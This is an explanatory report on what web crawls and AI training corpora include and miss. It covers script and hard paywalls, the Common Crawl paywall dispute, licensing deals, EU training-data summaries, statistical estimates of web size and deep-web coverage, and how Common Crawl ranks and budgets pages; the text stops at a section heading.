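With a hard paywall, the server sends an article only after checking that the reader has a subscription. An ordinary login works the same way, so a crawler without an account gets a login form or an error message. With a script paywall, the server sends the whole article to anyone who asks, and a script then hides it from non-subscribers. The *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg withhold the text on the server, according to *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025). *MIT Technology Review*, *National Geographic* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* put a pop-up over text that has already loaded.

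Many script paywalls are meters, which let each reader open a few articles for free. Papadopoulos, Athanasakis and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping out the Masses*, traced the steps of a popular one called Tinypass:

1. The reader's browser requests an article.
2. The news site returns the page, which includes a reference to Tinypass's script.
3. The browser downloads the script and runs it. The script identifies the reader from a cookie or, failing that, from details such as the browser's fonts and plugins.
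4. The script reports the visit to Tinypass's server, which replies with the number of free articles the reader has left.
5. If none are left, the script covers the article with an offer to subscribe.

CCBot runs no scripts, so it stops after step 2. By then it has the article, and the meter hasn't counted its visit.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to get past the paywalls of 32 news sites with simple tricks, such as deleting cookies or blocking the paywall's script. They got past all 28 that allowed some free reading, but none of the four that allowed no free reading. In a separate check of 115 sites, 48.2% obscured the article, 44.5% cut it short and 7.3% sent the reader to a login or subscription page. These figures don't show what share of paywalls run as scripts in the browser, because a site can shorten an article either there or on its server. The sample probably contains too many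 script paywalls, because the researchers found most of their sites by searching for known paywall scripts and the rest in browser extensions that help people avoid paywalls.

Publishers have a good reason to send the full text, because search engines can then index it. Google lets them mark which part of a page is for subscribers. But in August 2025 it added a warning to its guide *Fix Search-related JavaScript problems* that hiding text with a script "isn't a reliable way to limit access to the content".

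### The dispute over Common Crawl

On 4 November 2025, *The Atlantic* published an investigation by the journalist Alex Reisner. He reported that Common Crawl's archive held millions of paywalled articles, according to a summary by the marketing news site PPC Land, and that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon had trained models on the archive. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* quotes a passage in which Reisner wrote that the organisation appeared to be lying to publishers about this.

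Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denied that the organisation had lied and wrote that CCBot doesn't log in to sites, go "behind paywalls" or use any method to evade restrictions. Those claims about CCBot can all be true even if it requests a public address and receives a full article in return. But Skrenta also wrote, "We do not scrape paywalled material", and did not mention script paywalls. If "paywalled" means that a non-subscriber can't read the article in a browser, that statement is very hard to defend.

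Old articles are also difficult to remove because, according to the reply, Common Crawl can't edit its archive files once it has published them. When a publisher asks for removal, the organisation leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. Anyone who downloads the old files can presumably still extract the articles. Because addresses can be hidden, a search result of "no captures" doesn't prove that a page is missing from the archive, which matters to anyone using the index to measure coverage.

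In June 2026, Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting their content and remove protected material from its datasets (Southern, 2026, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*).

Researchers who use the data don't always expect it to contain such articles. *Infini-News* (2026) describes a collection of 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl's separate news crawl and states that it "inherently lacks paywalled content from premium outlets". That assumption is reasonable for hard paywalls but probably not for script paywalls.

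*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reports that the *New York Times*, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, showed that ChatGPT could reproduce articles meant for paying readers. So at least some of this text got into a commercial model, though we can't tell from the output alone whether it came from Common Crawl, OpenAI's own crawler or copies on other sites.

### What stays behind real gates

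Much more text sits on servers that check who is requesting it. Some of this text would be valuable in a pretraining corpus, though some should never be included.

| Material | Usual reason for the gate | What a corpus would gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscription journals | Payment | Research results and methods |
| Newspaper archives | Payment | Detailed records of past and local events |
| Legal and technical databases | Payment | Commentary on cases, industry standards, repair manuals |
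| Discord communities | Membership | Practical answers, mixed with personal talk |
| WhatsApp and WeChat groups | Privacy | Everyday language and some local knowledge, mixed with a lot of personal talk |
| Company documents | Confidentiality | Examples of how people do skilled work |
| Medical, bank and school records | Privacy | Little general knowledge, at a high risk to the people named |

Researchers write journal articles for strangers to read, and the paywall exists because someone has to pay for publishing them. Patient records are behind logins because they are private. Chat platforms can hold both kinds of material. A Discord community for a piece of software, for example, may hold the only explanation of some fault a few lines away from a member's home address. WhatsApp encrypts its messages so that even the company can't read them, and groups on WeChat, the main Chinese messaging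 app, are open only to members.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that Common Crawl leaves out pages that need a login, including a lot of social media. There seem to be no good estimates of how much useful text chat platforms hold. A question that people would have answered on a public forum fifteen years ago may now be answered in a closed group, where the crawl can't collect the answer.

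### Unlinked pages are not private

Some private documents can be opened without a login. Many services give a document a long, random address and let anyone who has the address open it. Suppose the harbour museum sends a donor a link of this kind to a contract. The donor's email filter may pass the link to a security service to check for malware, and the service may then list the address in a public report. Anyone who reads the report can then open the contract, even though no web page links to it.

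Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Spill*, looked for leaks of this kind. Between January and April 2025 they collected addresses from three security scanning services, sites where people paste text, and the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. One scanner, URLScan.io, supplied 90% of the addresses. The researchers then narrowed the list:

| Step | Addresses left |
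| --- | --- |
| Collect addresses from the five sources | 6,094,475 |
| Keep those whose wording or structure suggests sensitive content | 832,714 |
| Drop those that no longer open or that refuse access | 149,450 |
| Render each page and search its text, form fields and images for telltale terms | 12,331 |

About 43% of the 12,331 flagged pages exposed login tokens and similar credentials, and 20% exposed financial details. The flagged pages included 26 working password-reset links and 12 contracts or similar documents that a stranger could open on signing services. The researchers checked 232 of the flagged addresses by hand and judged 28 to be false alarms. They revisited 2,000 after 75 days, and 762 (38%) still opened without a login.

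These numbers don't measure how often pages across the web expose personal data, because Ramadan and colleagues searched mainly for sites that handle payments, logins and documents, and counted fairly minor exposures, such as an invoice number, along with serious ones. They also didn't test whether any crawler had saved the pages. CCBot finds most addresses through links and sitemaps, which would usually miss these pages. But it would fetch one if the address got into its database, and Common Crawl has relied on donated lists of addresses before. Corpus builders therefore still have to check the text itself for personal data, even if the crawler never logged in anywhere.

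### Licences

Developers can pay for gated text instead of crawling it. GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* reports that OpenAI signed a deal in May 2024 with News Corp, the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, and announced deals with *The Atlantic* and Vox Media a week later. The News Corp deal was reportedly worth $250 million over five years. *The Atlantic* was therefore an OpenAI partner when it ran Reisner's investigation, and free copies of news articles compete with what it sells. Google has made similar deals with Reddit and the programmers' question site Stack Overflow, according to the analyst firm CB Insights.

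Some publishers' robots.txt files now reflect their contracts with AI developers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected robots.txt files in September 2025 and found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* all admitted OpenAI's crawlers and refused others by name. They attribute this to licensing agreements. A researcher who finds few recent *Le Monde* articles in an open corpus therefore can't conclude that OpenAI also has few.

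Permission in robots.txt doesn't get a crawler past a hard paywall. OpenAI would need the *Wall Street Journal*'s publisher to deliver the articles or let OpenAI's crawler in. A deal also may not cover training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes partnerships that may include the right to show a partner's content to users, access to non-public archives, or both.

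Macpherson and Tumadóttir object in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (2026) that exclusive deals restrict access to data that used to be more widely available. They work for Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, which campaign for open access to information. Their worry seems justified for anyone who depends on open crawls, since a university group can't pay what OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp.

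### Books, free copies and users' uploads

Developers also have sources that don't require a deal with a login-protected or paywalled site. Anthropic lists "physical texts" and non-public datasets from businesses among the third-party material it may use. Printed books, once scanned, can supply knowledge that was never online.

The easiest way to get a journal article is often to find a free copy, because many researchers post their papers on preprint servers such as arXiv. Open licences give developers clearer permission, but they cover less text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an 8-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. The corpus includes news sites that publish under open licences, and it also draws on a search of 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with Creative Commons licences. A manual check of the 1,000 largest domains confirmed that the licence covered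 all the text on only 537 of them.

Copies in other archives are getting harder to reach. More than 340 local news sites in the US now limit the Internet Archive's access, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). Larger publishers, including the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, did so earlier because they feared that AI companies would train on the archived copies.

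Users can put gated text into a chatbot themselves, as when a subscriber pastes in an article for a summary or an engineer uploads a manual. OpenAI may train on individuals' conversations with ChatGPT unless they opt out. Anthropic uses conversations if the user has opted in or submitted them as feedback, or if they were flagged for breaking its rules. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe a related loophole. A site may block GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, but allow ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages that users ask about. The site's text can then enter the training corpus if the developer trains on chats without further filtering.

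AI browsers widen this route because they can read whatever page the user has open. CJR asked OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet for a 9,000-word subscriber-only article from *MIT Technology Review*, and both retrieved it in full because the text was already on the page, under the paywall pop-up. OpenAI says it doesn't train on pages seen in Atlas unless users opt in, and that even then it leaves out pages that block its training crawler. But Atlas can remember "key details" of what users read, and CJR says it is unclear how much OpenAI learns from articles that subscribers unlock.

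Company documents are perhaps the hardest material to get in bulk. OpenAI's summary describes a substitute, in which experienced professionals create new examples of the kind of work they do. These examples can teach a model what a good legal memo looks like, but not what is in a particular firm's files.

### What developers disclose

The best official evidence on all these routes comes from the European Union, whose AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the official template has separate sections for public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data and synthetic data. According to the trade publication PYMNTS,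 developers should list the top 10% of crawled domains by the amount of data collected, or 5% for smaller firms.

OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra 2 September 2026. It gives the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words), which is the template's top band and has no upper limit. On the sources, it discloses the following:

| Type of source | What OpenAI discloses for GPT-6 Astra |
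| --- | --- |
| Large public datasets | Text from Common Crawl, with no crawl dates |
| Commercial licences | Neither "yes" nor "no"; a general description of partnerships |
| Other private datasets | Yes, from unnamed third parties |
| Its own crawling | Yes, by GPTBot; kinds of site but no domain names |
| Users' conversations | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Work made for training | Yes, including work by professionals |

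OpenAI adds that its crawler is not designed to get around paywalls or read password-protected pages. It is unclear from this whether the crawler collects articles that a server sends in full and relies on a script to hide. The company also says it takes steps to apply sites' rules for GPTBot to text from public datasets. If it does so thoroughly, its corpus would exclude articles that CCBot saved from script-paywalled sites that refuse GPTBot. A commercial corpus could therefore contain less of this paywalled news than an open one.

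Other developers' summaries are often no more specific. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, found in August that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Most of those that used Common Crawl didn't say which version. In a later count, published in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab had found 80 summaries and believed that 46 models still lacked one. It gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The template does allow a useful answer, since a summary from the French company Pleias earned an A+ for both.

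An outsider can therefore tell that OpenAI has text that Common Crawl lacks, but not which text or how much. If a model was trained only on open crawls, text behind a hard paywall or login is usually missing from its training data, unless a copy exists elsewhere. For the largest commercial developers, a paywall or login is weak evidence that they lack text from big news publishers and platforms such as Reddit, since these have sold access. It is stronger evidence that they lack closed chats and personal records, which they mostly can't buy lawfully and would have to filter out if users uploaded them. Legal and technical databases could be among the private datasets that OpenAI doesn't name, but no public document shows whether they are.

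Small publishers are less likely to benefit from any of these routes. News Corp has decades of articles to sell and lawyers to negotiate the price. A local history society with a members-only journal has neither, and a developer would gain very little from a deal with it. Unless a member has pasted the journal into a chatbot, it is probably missing from both commercial and open corpora.

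## How much of the web do crawls miss?

How much of the web a crawl misses depends on which pages count as "the web". Coverage is the share of a specified set of pages that a crawl has fetched. For a small site, that set can be a list of all its pages. No such list exists for the whole web, and many sites generate new pages for as long as a crawler keeps requesting them.

### A share of what?

The number of web pages is, strictly speaking, infinite, because a site can generate new pages on request. Suppose the harbour museum adds a tide table with a "next day" link on every page. If the server works out each day's tides when asked, a crawler could follow the links indefinitely. Alpert and Hajaj (2008), two Google engineers, used a similar calendar to make this point. According to TechRadar's *Web has 1 trillion unique URLs*, Google had by then seen a trillion different addresses, not counting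 exact duplicates. Baack quotes Common Crawl's director as calling the web "practically infinite".

Menus that narrow down a list cause the same problem. Google's *Managing crawling of faceted navigation URLs* warns that they "can generate infinite URL spaces", and that a crawler can't tell whether one of these addresses is useful without fetching it. According to Google, a faulty relative link can also lead a crawler to any number of made-up addresses if the server answers requests for nonexistent pages as though they existed.

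The museum's boat search, for example, has 96,000 menu combinations for 1,800 boats. If the museum made a link for every combination, a crawler that fetched all 1,800 boat records but none of the result lists would have covered less than 2% of the addresses, even though it had the record for every boat.

### Estimating from overlap

Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake, because they can't list every one. They use a method that *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) traces to a Danish report on plaice from 1896 and an American one on waterfowl from 1930. For example, a biologist catches 400 fish, marks them and puts them back, then later catches 500 fish and finds marks on 200. Marked fish make up 40% of the second catch, so they probably make up about 40% of the lake's fish. Since 400 fish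 were marked, the lake probably holds about 1,000.

If the two samples have sizes n₁ and n₂ and share m members, the estimated total N is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 400 × 500 / 200 = 1,000

The same calculation works for two crawlers that fetch 400 and 500 pages, with 200 in common. Together they fetched 700 different pages, so the estimate implies that both missed another 300.

This only works if the two samples are independent, meaning that a page in one sample is no more likely than any other page to be in the other. Crawlers aren't independent, because they all find well-linked pages more easily. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 pages have many links and the other 600 have few:

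| Pages | Total | Crawler A fetches | Crawler B fetches | Expected in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many links | 400 | 300 | 320 | 240 |
| Few links | 600 | 100 | 180 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 500 | 270 |

The crawlers now share 270 pages instead of 200, so the formula gives 400 × 500 / 270, or about 741 pages. This estimate is about a quarter below the true total of 1,000, and it makes crawler A appear to cover 54% of the pages when it covers 40%. Statisticians call this greater-than-chance overlap positive dependence.

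The formula can also give a total that is much too high. This happens when one crawler collects mostly German pages and the other mostly English pages, because the two will share very few.

### What search engines covered in the 1990s

Steve Lawrence and C. Lee Giles of the NEC Research Institute applied this method to search engines in December 1997. They sent 575 queries from the institute's staff to six engines, downloaded every page the engines returned, and kept only those that contained the search terms (Lawrence and Giles, 1999, *Searching the Web*). They estimated that the web had at least 320 million pages, based on the overlap between the two largest engines, HotBot and AltaVista.

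They used "web" to mean the publicly indexable web, the pages that the major engines would consider for indexing. This excluded anything behind a search form or a login. They gave the figure as a lower bound because the engines all let site owners submit pages and favoured popular ones, so their indexes probably overlapped more than independent samples would. They used the two largest engines because these reached further into the less popular pages, which should weaken the dependence.

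Krishna Bharat and Andrei Broder, who worked for the computer maker Digital, had measured four engines a month earlier. (Broder later led the bow-tie study.) Bharat and Broder (1998), in *A technique for measuring the relative size and overlap*, describe a method that needs no access to an engine's index:

1. Build a list of about 400,000 words from pages in Yahoo's directory.
2. Send a few random words to one engine and pick a page at random from the first 100 results.
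3. Search the other engines for about eight of the rarest words on that page, to see whether they have it too.

The overlap between two search engines' indexes can be used to estimate their relative sizes. About 50% of the pages sampled from HotBot were also in AltaVista, while 39% of those sampled from AltaVista were also in HotBot. Both percentages refer to the same set of shared pages, so AltaVista's index must have been about 1.28 times as large as HotBot's (50 / 39).

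To convert their ratios into a number of pages, Bharat and Broder used AltaVista's reported size of 100 million pages. AltaVista had about half of the pages sampled from each of the other three engines, so they guessed that it had about half of the whole web, or at least of its static pages. That put the total at 200 million or more. They were most surprised that only 1.4% of the pages in the engines' combined coverage appeared in all four indexes.

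| Data from | Study | Estimated size of the web | AltaVista's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1997 | Bharat and Broder | At least 200 million pages | About 50% |
| December 1997 | Lawrence and Giles | At least 320 million pages | 28% |
| February 1999 | Lawrence and Giles | About 800 million pages | 15.5% |

AltaVista's estimated coverage fell by almost half in the last weeks of 1997, probably because the two teams sampled different kinds of page. Most of NEC's staff were scientists, who tended to search for obscure material that the engines covered badly. Bharat and Broder's random-word queries tended to return pages with a lot of text, which several engines were likely to have. When they sampled AltaVista's index directly instead of using queries, they found less overlap with other engines.

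In the 1999 study, Lawrence and Giles instead tried random internet addresses to see which had a web server, according to Rachel Chalmers's report for a technology news service. From the results they estimated that there were 2.8 million public servers. They then counted the pages on 2,500 servers and found a mean of 289 per server, which gives a total of about 800 million pages. Northern Light, the largest engine, had indexed 16% of that total, and eleven engines together had indexed 42%.

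In 2004, Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed the 1997 data with a model in which some pages are easier to catch than others. Their estimate, according to Paris, Paris and Baumann, was roughly 2.5 times the original, which would put the web at around 800 million pages already in December 1997. If Dobra and Fienberg were right, much of the web's apparent growth of two and a half times over the next 14 months came from the change of method.

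Newspapers soon reported Northern Light's 16% as a share of all the pages the public could read. Dahn (2000), in *Counting Angels on a Pinhead*, objected that "publicly indexable" does not mean "publicly accessible". Anyone could read US company filings through the regulator's search form, but they weren't counted in the 800 million indexable pages. Neither were most PDF files, because search engines at the time mainly indexed HTML and plain text. Dahn cites one estimate that the accessible web was about twice as large as the indexable part, which would cut Northern Light's share to 8%. About 9.8% of Northern Light's links were also dead, so its share of live indexable pages was about 14.4%.

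### Is the deep web 500 times larger?

The most famous figure about the deep web comes from BrightPlanet's *The Deep Web* (2001), the paper in which Michael Bergman introduced the term. The paper puts the deep web at about 500 times the size of the surface web. Bergman was the chairman of BrightPlanet, which sold software for searching many databases at once, and the journal that published the paper introduced it as a version of a document "designed as a marketing tool". The figure is therefore worth checking, and the paper gives enough detail to do so.

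BrightPlanet collected its data in March 2000 and made the estimate in three steps:

1. It estimated the number of sites with searchable databases from the overlap between published lists. The search company Lycos listed 5,081 and Infomine, an academic directory, listed 2,969. They had 156 in common, which gives 5,081 × 2,969 / 156, or about 96,700 sites.
2. It went through 700 randomly ordered sites until it had measured 100 of them. These had a mean of 5.43 million records each.
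3. It multiplied the two figures. With 100,000 sites, this gives 543 billion records, compared with about 1 billion pages on the surface web.

A similar calculation in bytes put the deep web at about 400 times the size of the surface web, and "500 times" is a compromise between the two results. The 2001 version of the paper raised the number of deep-web sites to 200,000 but kept the old totals, so its printed calculations are no longer correct. According to an endnote, the ratio still roughly holds because the surface web had also doubled.

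BrightPlanet's estimate of the number of sites is uncertain but not absurd. It compared three pairs of lists, which gave about 43,800, 68,500 and 96,700 sites, and preferred the highest figure. It argued that even that figure was too low, because people who compile lists tend to choose the same well-known databases. But it also chose the pair with Lycos and Infomine because one list was commercial and the other academic. Lists compiled for different purposes share fewer entries, which makes the estimate too high.

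The mean size is a much bigger problem. The median site had only 4,950 records, about a thousandth of the mean, so a few enormous sites account for nearly all the records. The 100 measured sites must have held 543 million records in total, and BrightPlanet reports that some individual sites held hundreds of millions. One or two such sites could have supplied most of the total, so a different random sample of 100 might have given a very different mean. BrightPlanet chose 100 sites to get a margin of error of 10%, but that rule applies to percentages, such as the share of sites that charge a fee, and not to a mean that depends so heavily on a few extreme values.

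BrightPlanet's list of the 60 largest sites also shows that much of the deep web, by volume, was not text a language model could learn much from. The sites on the list total about 750 terabytes, and the US National Climatic Data Center and NASA's archive of Earth observations make up 78% of that. PubMed, an index of medical research with far more readable text, accounts for 41 gigabytes, or about 0.005%.

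### A random sample of databases

A later survey, described in *Accessing the Deep Web* (Bin He and colleagues, 2007), tried random internet addresses instead of using published lists. In April 2004, the researchers tested one million of the roughly 2.2 billion addresses in use. They found 2,256 web servers, 126 of which had at least one searchable database. After excluding login forms, sign-up forms and boxes that only search a site's ordinary pages, they counted 190 databases. They scaled this up to all addresses and allowed for databases more than three links from a home page, which gave an estimate of about 450,000 databases on the whole web. This is probably too low, because several websites can share one internet address and the survey didn't try to separate them.

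Bin He and colleagues didn't estimate how much the databases held, so their survey neither confirms nor refutes the claim of 500 times. They did classify the 190 databases by content, and found that 147 held structured records, such as a book's title, format and price, and 43 held articles, images or other media. About half were on non-commercial subjects, such as health, government and education, whereas Lawrence and Giles had found that 83% of surface websites were commercial.

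The survey also tested how much of this content search engines already had. The researchers picked 20 of the databases, retrieved five pages from each by typing in random words, and looked for those 100 pages in three search engines:

| Search engine | Share of the 100 database pages it had indexed |
| --- | --- |
| Google | 32% |
| Yahoo | 32% |
| MSN | 11% |
| At least one of the three | 37% |
| None | 63% |

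More than a third of the pages behind search forms were already on the surface web, some of them probably because the sites also offered lists of links to browse. The margin of error for this share would be nearly ten percentage points either way with 100 independent pages, and it is wider here because pages from the same database are likely to be indexed or missed together.

These results are also a good test of overlap estimation, because here the true total is known. Google and Yahoo each had 32 pages and shared 27 of them. The formula gives 32 × 32 / 27, or about 38 pages, but there were 100. The estimate is too low because both engines had found mostly the same easy pages.

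### Why "90% of the web is deep" is not a measurement

Popular explanations of the deep web often say that it makes up 90% of the web, usually without a date or a method. The figure doesn't come from Bergman's estimate, since a deep web 500 times the size of the surface web would be 99.8% of the total. The figure also lacks a unit. The deep web's shares of sites, pages and bytes would be very different, as the climate archives show, and a share of all possible pages has no meaning if sites can generate them without end.

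Even a sound figure from 2000 would be out of date, because search engines have since reached more of these records by submitting forms and following sitemaps and ordinary links. Bergman's method counted every record in a searchable database as deep, but search engines could already reach about a third of the database pages tested in 2004. No recent survey seems to repeat either study.

### Estimating coverage from repeated crawls

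Researchers can no longer compare search engines as easily as they could in the 1990s, but Common Crawl and other archives have long series of crawls by the same crawler, which may be more useful. Paris, Paris and Baumann use such a series in place of the two samples. Michael Paris works for the Common Crawl Foundation.

The difficulty is that the web changes between crawls. If an address appears in January's crawl but not in July's, the crawler may have missed it, or the page may have disappeared. The researchers separate these possibilities with an urn model, in which a crawl is like drawing balls at random from a large container. Each round has two steps:

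1. A share α of the addresses survives from the previous round, and new addresses replace the rest, so the total stays the same.
2. The crawler draws a fixed number of addresses at random. These make up a share c of the total, which is the crawl's coverage.

Take any address from the first crawl. The chance that it still exists after t rounds is α multiplied by itself t times, or αᵗ. If it does still exist, the chance that the crawler draws it again is c. The share of the first crawl that reappears t rounds later should therefore be:

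overlap after t rounds = c × αᵗ

With no time between the crawls, t is 0 and the overlap is c. Nobody has two independent crawls from the same moment, but c can be estimated from crawls made at different times. The logarithm of the overlap should fall in a straight line as the gap between crawls grows. The slope of that line gives α, and extending the line back to a gap of zero gives c.

The researchers tried this on the German Academic Web, an archive of university websites. Its crawler starts from about 150 university sites, works outwards, and stops after about 100 million records. They compared 15 crawls made between 2013 and 2021 and found that a straight line fitted very well (R² = 0.95). It gave a coverage of about 0.46 and a survival rate of about 0.73 a year, which means that half of the addresses disappear in about 2.2 years. The model then predicts these overlaps:

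| Time between two crawls | Calculation | Expected overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.46 | 46% |
| 1 year | 0.46 × 0.73 | 34% |
| 2 years | 0.46 × 0.73² | 25% |
| 4 years | 0.46 × 0.73⁴ | 13% |

If each crawl holds 46% of the total, the total is about 217 million addresses. This is the number of addresses this crawler could have collected, given its starting points and rules, not the number of pages on German university websites.

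The 46% figure is probably too high, for the same reason that the search engine studies underestimated the size of the web. A crawler that starts from the same 150 sites every time tends to collect the same nearby pages. The researchers check for this bias by measuring how far individual pairs of crawls fall from the fitted line. But if the bias raises every overlap by the same proportion, it moves the whole line up without changing those distances, so it can't be distinguished from better coverage.

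Estimated coverage also rose over the years. Either the crawler became more efficient or there were fewer addresses to find, and the model can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A core that stays and a shell that changes

Real crawls are more likely to include some addresses than others. A university's home page will be in every crawl, while a notice about a cancelled lecture may appear in one or none. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris and colleagues tested whether a single-urn model could still describe the results.

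They also counted the total number of different addresses found over a run of successive crawls. This total rises quickly if each crawl brings in mostly new material and slowly if the crawler keeps returning to the same places. If the simple urn model were right, this total would give the same values of c and α as the overlaps between pairs of crawls, but it didn't for either the German archive or Common Crawl. The overlaps mostly reflect addresses that keep coming back, while the total mostly reflects new ones.

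Paris and colleagues therefore divided the urn in two. A core, with share κ of the total, never disappears and is in every crawl. The rest, which they call the shell, comes and goes as before. Their formula for the overlap becomes:

overlap after t rounds = κ + (1 − κ) × c × αᵗ

Here c and α describe only the shell. As the gap grows, the overlap now levels off instead of falling towards zero, because the core is always there. Strictly, it should level off at the core's share of a crawl, not its share of the whole population. The core's share of a crawl is a little larger because a crawl takes everything in the core but only part of the shell, so the fitted values of κ may be slightly too high.

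For Common Crawl's archives from 2020 to 2025, both measurements gave a core of about 0.4. Their estimates of coverage in the shell still differed, probably because the shell contains many kinds of site that a single number can't describe. For the German archive, the new model gave a core of only 0.06.

The 0.4 figure for Common Crawl counts domains and the 0.06 figure for the German archive counts individual addresses, so they do not show that Common Crawl has a much more stable view of the web. A domain counts as present if the crawl has any page from it. Common Crawl has three of the six pages on the museum's original site, so its coverage of the museum is 100% by domain and 50% by page. Domains also tend to last longer than the pages on them. The number of pages matters more for training data because the pages contain the text, but neither paper gives a figure for Common Crawl's coverage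 of pages.

Such a figure would be hard to get from this model. Because CCBot returns less often to pages that rarely change, two successive crawls share fewer pages than random draws would, so the model would produce a low estimate of coverage. The crawl's contents also depend on which known addresses Common Crawl chooses to fetch. As Paris and colleagues acknowledge, even the core partly depends on these choices, because it consists of whatever the crawler's rules keep in every crawl.

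### Pages that no crawler can catch

None of the overlap methods can count pages that every crawler is unable to reach, and better statistics can't fix this. In the earlier example, two crawlers fetched 400 and 500 pages and had 200 in common. If the site also has 1,800 boat records behind a search form that neither crawler can submit, none of those three numbers changes. The estimate is still 1,000 pages, and the first crawler still appears to cover 40% of the site. Its real coverage is 400 out of 2,800, or about 14%.

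More crawls don't help either, because a page that has no chance of being fetched never appears in the overlaps between them. Models that allow some pages to be harder to fetch than others, such as the one in Dobra and Fienberg's reanalysis, can correct for pages with a small chance of being fetched, but not for pages with none. The urn model's 46% is therefore a share of the pages the German crawler could reach, and it would be the same if the universities had ten times as many pages behind logins.

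Detecting these pages requires starting from a list that doesn't come from a crawler. Bin He and colleagues did this on a small scale by querying 20 databases and looking for the results in search engines. Paris, Paris and Baumann mention another version, in which researchers take names from a reference database and check how many appear in an archive. Both approaches can reveal material that no crawl has reached, but only material of the kind on the list. The museum could use its boat register to find out how many boat records Common Crawl lacks, but not to discover that the flood memoir is missing too.

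## How does Common Crawl decide which known pages to leave out?

Common Crawl's archive is missing many pages that its crawler, CCBot, could easily fetch. These pages have ordinary links, need no scripts or login, and are already in Common Crawl's database of addresses. CCBot skips them because its crawl budget limits how many pages it will fetch in total or from any one host.

In August 2023, Common Crawl's database held 25 billion addresses, according to Baack. A monthly crawl that year tried to fetch about 4 billion, so it left out roughly five in every six. Some of the omitted addresses were dead links, duplicates or spam, but many were ordinary pages.

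Common Crawl could fetch more pages by buying more machines. Its director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would include more lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk, which users would have to filter out. Whether the director is right depends on how Common Crawl ranks pages and whether the lower-ranked ones are worse.

### Harmonic centrality

Since 2017, Common Crawl has ranked sites by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links it takes to reach a site from all the others. For a host x, the formula is:

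H(x) = sum of 1 / d(y, x) over every other host y

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A host that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a host two links away adds 1/2, and a host three links away adds 1/3. If no path leads from y to x, y adds nothing.

Suppose the web consists of four hosts. The town council and the local newspaper link to each other, the harbour museum links to the council, and a rowing club links to the museum.

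| Host | From the council | From the newspaper | From the museum | From the rowing club | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town council | – | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2.50 |
| Newspaper | 1 | – | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.83 |
| Harbour museum | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1.00 |
| Rowing club | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.00 |

The newspaper and the museum each have one host linking directly to them. The newspaper scores nearly twice as high because its link comes from the council, which every other host can reach. The museum's own link to the council doesn't raise its score, since only incoming paths count. The formula doesn't use the content of the pages, so however good the museum's pages were, its score would stay at 1 until another host linked to it.

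Google's PageRank gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages. Harmonic centrality treats all hosts as equal and uses only distance. Common Crawl prefers it because it is harder to manipulate with fake links. The likely reason is that a thousand fake sites can add at most a thousand points to the site they promote, while a well-connected site collects a fraction of a point from nearly all of the many millions of other sites. Spam is a danger to crawlers. In October 2017, according to Nagel, CCBot fetched 56 million pages from a cluster of linked spam sites, 1.5% of that month's crawl.

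The two measures can rank the same site quite differently. In one of Nagel's examples, Stanford University's domain came 78th by harmonic centrality and 337th by PageRank.

Common Crawl computes the ranks from three monthly crawls and uses them to guide the next three. The calculation therefore includes only links on pages that CCBot has already fetched. If the museum's admirers mostly write on sites that Common Crawl skips, their links there don't raise the museum's rank.

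### From rank to budget

Common Crawl works out the ranks that set budgets for whole domains, such as example.org with all its subdomains. Nagel gives the limits for 2022:

| Limit | Highest-ranked domains | Domains ranked below 64 million, or new to the crawler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addresses per domain | 35 million | 1,000 |
| Addresses per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains | 500,000 | 6 |

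The limits for domains in between follow a logarithmic scale. Rank also affects discovery, because Common Crawl always samples the sitemaps or home pages of top-ranking domains for new addresses, but only sometimes samples those of lower-ranked domains.

To choose between pages within a domain, the crawler divides the domain's score among them according to the links that lead to each one, so a home page usually scores higher than a record that only one list links to. It then raises the priority of new addresses and of those it hasn't visited for a while. According to Baack, the score a page needs to be crawled depends on the monthly quota.

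Suppose the museum has ordinary links to all 1,800 of its boat records and is in the lowest group of domains. Under the 2022 limits, CCBot would take at most 800 pages from the museum's host in one crawl. Later crawls would probably fetch the remaining records, since they would count as new. But a corpus built from a single snapshot, as C4 was, would lack at least 1,000 of the records.

### An early case from online shops

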